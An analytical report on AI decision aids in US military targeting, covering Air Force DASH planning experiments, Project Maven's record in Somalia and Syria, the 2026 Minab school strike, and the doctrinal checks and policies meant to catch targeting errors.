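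The tools could match people and still produce many plans that would fail, if people working against the clock do the same. The Air Force did not publish the human score for DASH-2. Henley also describes a case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That tool was therefore wrong about three times in ten during the experiment, and the higher figure is an estimate, not a result.

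Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which kind of sensor suits the weather. An officer would immediately reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but a plan that depends on a camera seeing through cloud looks fine unless the officer checks the forecast and knows the sensor's limits.

Somebody has to check the system's plans for errors, which reduces the time it saves. The staff wrote three plans in 16 minutes and the system produced ten in 8 seconds, a 400-fold difference in rate. Suppose 70% of the system's plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three by hand. An officer who stopped at the first valid plan would need about three minutes on average. That is still a large saving, about fivefold, but it assumes that the officer catches every subtle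 error.

More output can make mistakes harder to catch. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. Staff couldn't read them all, so they would need another program to rank them, and an error in that ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

### Did the best tool beat the people?

DASH-3 produced the strongest result for the software. Teams from six companies and one from the Air Force worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

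The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. The top score in a test tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose six tools each produce 20 plans, and all have a true rate of 85%. The chance that a given tool gets at least 19 right is about 18%, but the chance that at least one of the six does is about 69%. An air force that announced only the top score would therefore probably report 95% or more for a tool that is right 85% of the time.

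A buyer can sensibly choose the best tool, but should then test it again on new problems and use the second score. The 48% was apparently a result for the people as a group, so a fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the average team.

Luck in choosing the winner probably doesn't explain a 49-point gap, though. The test conditions are a bigger problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). He said most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

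Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each weapon worked. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered details. Those tools' better recall would be a real advantage in war. But the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the text so that its program could process them. The tool's 97% was partly the result of this human preparation, which a headquarters might not have time for when the data change every hour.

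The test also did little to check whether developers had fixed the kind of weather-related fault that Claude described in DASH-2, because the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce more workable plans than stressed people facing unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the tool would do better than an experienced staff doing its usual work. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

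The published scores did not cover the choice of target or harm to civilians, because both the people and the software accepted the problems as they were set.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence about harm has to come from real strikes, and the only published before-and-after comparison for Maven concerns Somalia. Shabibi (2026) wrote it for The Intercept, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, in partnership with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Airwars' own version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date. Dividing these figures gives the last row below.

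| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than before. The other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher number of deaths per strike.

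That higher toll may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk per strike had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur roughly a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is much too large to be due to chance.

### Could the rules explain the rise?

They could explain all of it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this meant the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

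The "before" period therefore includes about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser rules. The looser rules would likely have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths in the "after" period even without Maven.

Reports of civilian deaths under the new rules predate Maven's arrival. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* describes an investigation in which Amnesty International attributed five deaths to US strikes in October and November 2017. A US official called Amnesty's conclusions incorrect. According to Horn Diplomat, air strikes in Somalia were already increasing before Trump took office.

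Later events also suggest that the number of strikes follows policy. Osman (2026), in *Trump Is Already Outpacing His First-Term Record Number of Airstrikes on Somalia*, reported in July 2026 that the second Trump administration had passed the first's record for airstrikes on Somalia. If that record stood between the two administrations, Maven spread across the US military in those years without causing a new peak in strikes there.

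It isn't clear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Later, with support from a contractor, they found it sometimes helpful. The "after" column includes strikes made while Maven was disconnected, which can't be attributed to it.

Maven may still have caused some of the extra strikes that the looser rules allowed, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. The two changes could also have made each other worse, because a wrong detection is more dangerous when officers no longer need near certainty. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars, so testing there may not have been very careful.

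A better analysis would compare strikes with and without Maven, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the data, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. Bot Mutiny likewise concludes that the figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. The evidence does support a more limited claim in Shabibi's article, that nothing shows Maven reduced harm.

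### How reliable are the counts?

The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US strikes since 2007. The November analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, and probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility. Other forces also bomb Somalia. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported".

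How thoroughly researchers looked for deaths may also have changed partway through the "after" period, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019.

US Africa Command's count of civilian deaths is far lower. The War Horse reported that the command had admitted killing only four civilians in Somalia, in strikes in April 2018 and February 2019. Both dates are after Maven arrived, but four deaths are too few to show a trend. The command also had an interest in a low count. The Intercept reported that experts worried the relaxed standards could lead the command to count dead civilians as combatants.

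The Intercept later published the Pentagon's investigation of the April 2018 strike, which killed a woman and a child. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), this was the first time such an investigation of a drone strike in Africa had become public. Unless more of these investigations are published, outsiders can't check what the crews saw or whether an algorithm had drawn their attention to it.

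### The Barisha strike

One case shows how a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends.

Shabibi reports that Maven's AI detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle Barakat was in. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

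The software succeeded at detection, finding a vehicle that people had missed. But a model trained to find vehicles cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters coming to defend the compound or labourers going home. Someone had to make that judgement during a raid, probably very quickly. If the observers had never noticed the vehicle, it might have passed through Barisha safely.

The public evidence is thin. The report of Maven's role comes from Manson's 2026 book, and Barakat's account comes from interviews with the US broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. It is therefore not known what label the software gave the vehicle, what else the commander knew or how long the decision took. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a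 register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

### Can better detection save civilians?

There is a good argument that these systems can help crews make fewer mistakes. If someone walks into the area when a crew is about to fire, a program that detects the person sooner than the crew would gives them more time to stop. The program doesn't get tired, and it can monitor the edge of the picture while the crew watches the target.

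The best evidence that the systems make fewer mistakes than people is a single incident. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the shepherd. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven detected the shepherd in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video.

This was a direct comparison on the same video, which most claims about Maven lack. But it was only one video, and the team knew beforehand that it showed a shepherd. The false alarm rate also matters, because a model that mistakes trees for people will find a shepherd quickly too, but crews will soon ignore it. The evidence would be much stronger if the team had run Maven on a few hundred recordings, with and without civilians, and published how often it gave a useful warning.

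Supporters also point to strikes that went wrong without AI. During the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. A detector might have helped if the crew had failed to see people near the target, but it would have helped much less if the crew had seen them and misjudged who they were, as may have happened at Barisha.

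Another member of the team told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that killed friendly troops in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human." In the tank test reported in 2024, however, the machine did worse than humans, so the second claim is not true in general.

CSIS argues more carefully that Maven can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous, because people validate the AI's labels. That is possible if people spend some of the time saved on checking targets, but CSIS gives no error rates from before and after Maven to show that they do. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of Palantir's reply includes no figures.

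An increase in strikes could outweigh even a large improvement in accuracy. When strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% for the total to stay at 25. If a detector had cut deaths per strike by a third, the total would still have risen to about 40.

Whether commanders use better detection to strike more carefully or more often is a policy choice, but the software influences it. According to a review in Inside Story, Manson argues that blaming policy shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use the AI. The reviewer replies that policy and software can't be separated, because people also choose the software's settings. For example, whoever sets the confidence threshold decides how many mistakes the analysts will have to catch.

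## Why did the United States strike a school in Minab, and what part did software play?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the US military struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The military's preliminary finding is that it did so because its records still classified the building as part of a naval base, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The site entered the target database more than ten years ago, before Project Maven existed, so the error did not begin with an AI system misidentifying the school. Software may still have contributed by passing on the old label, or by leaving staff with less time and less reason to check it.

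### From naval compound to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and a Revolutionary Guard base form a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

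The school was one of more than 30 that share a name and serve families tied to the Guard and other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers on the base next door, and others came from the local Baluch minority, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school but that the people who develop targets did not know.

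Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Public accounts do not explain what these reviews involved. If reviewers compared the entry only with the evidence already attached to it, every review would have confirmed the same mistake. The repeated reviews might also have made the entry look more trustworthy.

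Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence and play area had been visible for at least two years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That may be right, because a fence and some paint are easy to overlook when the site is recorded as a "naval facility", although the 2019 analyst did notice them.

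### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects and analyses intelligence for the Pentagon, maintains the target database. The core of the database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates.

The agency plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, but The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing deficiencies. When asked about these flaws, the DIA did not address them directly and pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

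MARS might have prevented the strike if it had linked the analyst's note to the target entry, but it would also have needed a rule for handling records that disagree. Under a rule that gave priority to the official database, the building would still have been listed as a naval facility. A safer rule would block any strike on the building until someone had resolved the conflict, although with a long target list this could block many strikes.

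Maven Smart System can pass on an outdated entry even when it works correctly, just as pairing software can pass on the wrong label for a truck. It shows the site listed as a naval facility on the map, includes it when an officer asks for naval targets, and recommends a weapon for it.

The process can also make weak evidence look strong. An officer might see a map symbol, a place on a ranked list and a language model's summary that all indicate the building is military. These look like three separate sources, but all come from one old record.

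According to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven is said to have adopted the wrong classification in this way. That is plausible given how the software works, but no public document confirms it.

### The decision to go ahead

Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that, before the strike, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and that analysts could not update all the information in time.

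It is also unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Officers at Central Command then used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. News of the bombing of Tehran came at around 9:40 a.m., and staff began phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. The Associated Press reports that one father heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving the school with his 10-year-old son. He had offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. Iranian authorities put the first strikes in the area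 at roughly 10:45, according to Newswav.

The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound. TIME (2026) reported that a video located by the investigative group Bellingcat appears to show a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile, hitting a clinic near the school. Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school itself. Newswav describes at least six strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school, while Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) says the military hit the school at least twice. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

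Michael Page of Human Rights Watch told TIME that the school seemed "to be precisely targeted". This fits the explanation that the record was wrong, because the missiles apparently went where planners had sent them rather than straying through a fault in the weapon or its guidance.

### How many people died?

Most estimates of the death toll fall between 150 and 175. The most transparent comes from Airwars, which spent months confirming the victims' identities. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and another 95 to 111 injured.

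Other counts are less detailed. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including 120 children. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 dead.

Reports conflict on the death toll that Iran gave. The Associated Press says that state media counted a total of 168 dead, but a CNN story carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gives the Iranian figure as 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. The lower total is more likely, because the higher one would mean that Airwars had failed to identify 45 of the children. The Iranian government has made 168 a symbol (its football team wore the number on pins at the World Cup), and it has not published a full list of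 names. The condition of the bodies also made an exact count difficult.

### The case that people were to blame

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, had caused the strike. According to Semafor, the base at Minab would have been a deliberate target, on a list that the US had built over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is a known, fixed target.

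This account is convincing about where the error began. People entered the site in the database and reviewed it without correcting the record, and no public evidence suggests that a vision model ever labelled the school as military.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But someone would have had to set up the search. Maven was in use during the campaign, and no account describes it finding the school. The argument is a good reason to build such a check, but it does not show that the software in use in February made the strike less likely.

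In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) object that public debate has centred on the narrow question of whether AI misidentified the school. Software can contribute to a bad strike without misidentifying anything, for instance if planners rely on it for a check it does not perform. The Semafor report did not rule that out, and later reporting suggests it may have happened.

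### What Bloomberg reported in September

On 20 September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The Russian daily Vedomosti (2026) summarised the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Kalinin's (2026) summary in a Ukrainian magazine likewise lists Maven alongside the old data and images.

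The fullest summary is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings the article describes, which treat AI as one cause among several. Another cause was cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed Minab before the strike. Maven had reduced the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

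If that is accurate, it is a clear example of automation bias, specifically an error of omission, because staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. But if Maven had no function for detecting stale records, it would have displayed correct and incorrect entries the same way, so the lack of an alert was not evidence that the record was correct. It is unclear from the summaries how many people had this expectation, whether they included anyone who handled the Minab entry, or where they got the idea.

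Bloomberg's account, in which staff trusted software too much, seems to conflict with CNN's, in which commanders ignored correct software warnings that the intelligence was old. The target-development platform in CNN's account may be a different program from Maven. The warnings may also have concerned the age of the records in general, while staff expected Maven to identify specific contradictions. Commanders could then have ignored the general warnings while staff in the same headquarters assumed that the software would catch anything serious.

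Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is fair, because the data belonged to the DIA. The second is harder to judge without knowing what the Pentagon ordered and what Palantir told users to expect. If the contract did not include a check for stale records, the Pentagon shares responsibility because it bought a fast planning tool without one. Whatever the contract said, someone should have told the officers using the software what its limits were.

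The school could quite possibly have been hit without Maven, since the wrong entry, the repeated reviews and the precise missiles did not depend on it. If Maven contributed, it was most likely by increasing the pace of the strikes. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a shorter list would have given analysts more time to re-check old entries. But commanders chose that pace, and CNN's sources say they also chose to ignore the alerts. The evidence that human failures caused the strike is strong. Software may plausibly have made it more likely, but the evidence for that is mostly second-hand.

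### What changed afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target. According to the company's description, quoted by Erfan, it looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This shows that such a check was technically possible within months, but does not prove that Palantir was at fault for not providing it earlier.

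There seems to be no public evidence of how well the function works. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a detection rate or a false alarm rate, or said whether the function would have flagged the school using only the information available on 27 February.

Whether software could catch the error depends on what it can read. If it sees only the target entry, it may find no inconsistency, because the naval label and old pictures agree. It would need access to the tool containing the 2019 note, to recent imagery or to public sources. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. This would probably have caught the Minab error, but it would help less with a school that no map shows. An enemy could also exploit it by listing a military building as a school.

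Someone then has to check the alerts. Suppose a target list has 10,000 entries, of which 20 are now civilian sites, and the function catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce about 515 alerts, and only 16 of them would be right. At ten minutes each, ten analysts could check them all in a little over one eight-hour day, which is little work for removing 16 civilian sites from the list. But commanders in a hurry might skip these alerts too, and the function would miss the other four civilian sites.

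TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described Palantir as focusing on civilian protection. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, but it does not seem to have announced that it has finished MARS or connected the separate intelligence databases to the official one.

### An unreleased report

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. According to Cohen, Central Command never ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source said senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undermined President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official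 said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a first draft of the report in April, which Central Command kept. The official told CNN the failures went back years and needed further examination, but other sources said the command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. That could have kept useful lessons from commanders still choosing targets in Iran.

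Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine asked for answers by 14 August on why the school had stayed on the list and who still had to approve the report. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the Associated Press that he expected a full report.

Trump first blamed Iran, then said on 9 March, "Whatever the report shows, I'm willing to live with that report," according to PolitiFact. In the summer he said "I don't think it was us", and later conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible. By 9 September the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told Bloomberg later that month that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon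 spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and explain what had happened.

The Pentagon has not publicly held anyone responsible for the Minab strike, and there seem to be no reports of anyone being disciplined. Human Rights Watch argues that the preliminary findings already show a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake", because an attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. That argument applies even if nobody knew the building was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

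## Who is supposed to catch the errors, and do they?

US doctrine sets out six checks between a possible target and a strike, and requires all of them except target vetting. If the strike goes wrong, an inquiry is supposed to follow. The Pentagon has not published how many errors any of the checks catch.

### The checks in order

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) contains the main rules for targets that staff prepare in advance, though the military may have revised it since. Kane and Chaudhry note that joint doctrine also calls for positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

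| Check | Question | Who answers it | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of the detection | Is the object what the software says it is? | An analyst | Yes |
| Target vetting | Is the intelligence about the target accurate? | Intelligence agencies | No |
| No-strike list | Is the place protected? | Targeting staff | Yes |
| Estimate of civilian harm | What would the weapon do to people and buildings nearby? | Targeting staff | Yes |
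| Legal advice | Would the strike comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | A military lawyer, who recommends but does not decide | Yes |
| Approval | Should the strike go ahead? | A commander, or an officer with delegated authority | Yes |
| Inquiry afterwards | What happened, and why? | Analysts or an investigating officer | Partly up to the command |

"Validation" has two meanings here. In Maven Smart System, it means an analyst confirms a yellow box. In doctrine, it is a later step in which an officer, advised by a lawyer, confirms that a target fits the commander's guidance and the law.

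To vet a target, the command sends its file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the National Security Agency, and each one votes. The standards include an invented example in which the agencies vet a shipping company that works for a terrorist group. The NGA agrees with the file but asks the command to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on an old image as a "Recreation Area" and to count it when considering civilian harm. A similar correction might have saved the school in Minab, which had a play area.

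The agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the command asks for an expedited answer. They can sometimes reply faster, but the standards warn that their capacity is limited. A commander may skip vetting, although the standards advise against it and say it may significantly increase the risk to the operation.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets the policy for the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm, both of which depend on someone having classified the target correctly. The list holds places whose recorded function is protected, so a school recorded in the database as a naval facility may not be on it. The estimate mostly covers the target's surroundings. Staff record the distance and direction of the nearest protected building if it is close enough for the weapon to damage, but the estimate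 is not designed to discover that the target itself is a school.

Doctrine once included another limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A strike expected to kill more civilians than this number needed higher approval. The military dropped the limit in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using data on weapons and past strikes.

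When a truck turns up during an operation, four agencies rarely have time to vote on it, so the analyst who identifies it and the commander who gives approval have to catch most of the errors.

### Old targets and old records

A target can also become wrong after it has passed every check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore have each command set a limit on how old the intelligence behind a target may be. Once the intelligence is older than that, the target is no longer valid. The Joint Chiefs also say staff should recheck the images in a target file every five years, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis.

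These rules have gaps. While a target stays on the list, the agencies vet it again only if someone notices a significant change in how the site is used, and such changes are hard to notice. An analyst who reviews an old image and finds nothing wrong adds the word "REVALIDATED" and the date, so an image that is years old can carry a recent date. Only certain organisations can correct a record in the main database. Anyone else has to send them a change request. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 ever sent one.

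More checks therefore add less protection than their number suggests. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the errors. If they work from separate evidence, one error in eight gets past all three. If they all read the same record and miss the same errors, half get through, as with a single reviewer. Vetting brings in people with other evidence, so making it optional weakens the process more than the loss of one check in six would suggest.

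### How much time is there for each target?

The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds, but several people can work at once. As an illustration only, having 20 people on duty around the clock would allow about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. That would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Only 20 people, each working one shift, would have less than ten minutes per target.

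In twenty-nine minutes, staff can look at recent images and search for a building's name. But that time has to cover every pre-strike check in the table and any recommendations the staff reject. If the software proposed 3,000 targets and the staff chose 1,000, the time for each proposal would again fall to under ten minutes.

Suppose that 2% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Ten wrong strikes would remain if reviewers caught half of the errors, and two if they caught 90%. At the same error rate, the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days would include 260 errors, and reviewers who caught half would miss 130. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how much the number of wrong strikes depends on the share of errors caught, which nobody outside the Pentagon knows.

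Preparing targets before a war leaves much more time to check new ones. If staff had prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets in peacetime, the 20 people could spend ten minutes rechecking each of those and still have more than three hours for each of the 100 new ones. If most of the list was ready beforehand, a hurried first day is not a good excuse for skipping the checks.

Preparing targets in advance means much of the work is done when it is less urgent but also gets less attention. To vet 3,000 sites once a year for just one country, agencies that also have other work would have to vet about 12 every working day. As a war goes on and the prepared targets run out, more of the list will be new, and the 48 hours for an expedited answer will often be too long.

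Commanders can also leave the time unused, as they did before the Minab strike by the account in The New Arab.

### Does the Pentagon's weapons directive cover decision aids?

Those who are supposed to catch the errors mostly don't. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Under the 2023 version, developers are to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, and senior officials are to oversee development, testing and use.

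The strongest safeguard in the Pentagon directive is a requirement that senior officials review weapons that combine a high degree of autonomy with the ability to kill. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no system had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop.

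Software that only recommends targets would almost certainly not require this review, because a person still selects each target. The directive also doesn't set a minimum time for that person to consider a recommendation, list the evidence they must see, or limit the software's error rate, so an officer who approves 40 recommendations an hour without opening any images would not clearly violate it.

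President Trump's June order allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on 3 September, so the 2023 text may have changed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

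### The Pentagon's 2026 AI policy

The department's newer AI policy covers decision aids, but its main purpose is to get them into use faster. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law.

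There is a reasonable case for speeding up security reviews. Certifying that software is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a newer model may have replaced the one under review. Kane and Chaudhry would use provisional approvals to shorten the process. But they would keep a separate test of whether the model does what its vendor claims, and they argue that no Pentagon office can currently run such tests at the scale required.

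One of the four main aims of Trump's June order was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable. The order called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but named no office to do the assurance work and provided no money. Congress had separately authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI. By August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

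A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would fill part of the gap. It would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that materially influences target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to strike, Brian Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That wording would clearly cover software like Maven. Hudson wants Congress to go further and require that, whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, a system be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review is finished. An automatic pause would strongly pressure a command to investigate quickly. But in a war it could also take away a tool that was not at fault, and an enemy could try to trigger a pause with false reports.

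### The law of war

The law of war applies to an attack regardless of what software the attacker uses. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

How much checking is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and software can increase or reduce it. A commander under fire may have no time to search for a building's name. But if a program can compare 1,000 target entries with a public map in a few minutes, it is hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

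In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo applies the duty to take precautions to the use of old data. Bo says that targeting platforms have functions that let planners choose which data to use and that flag old data. On this view, failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty. The argument is strong if the people concerned had such a function and knew about it, but weaker if the command had bought software without one. Even then, the command would have had to check the data some other way.

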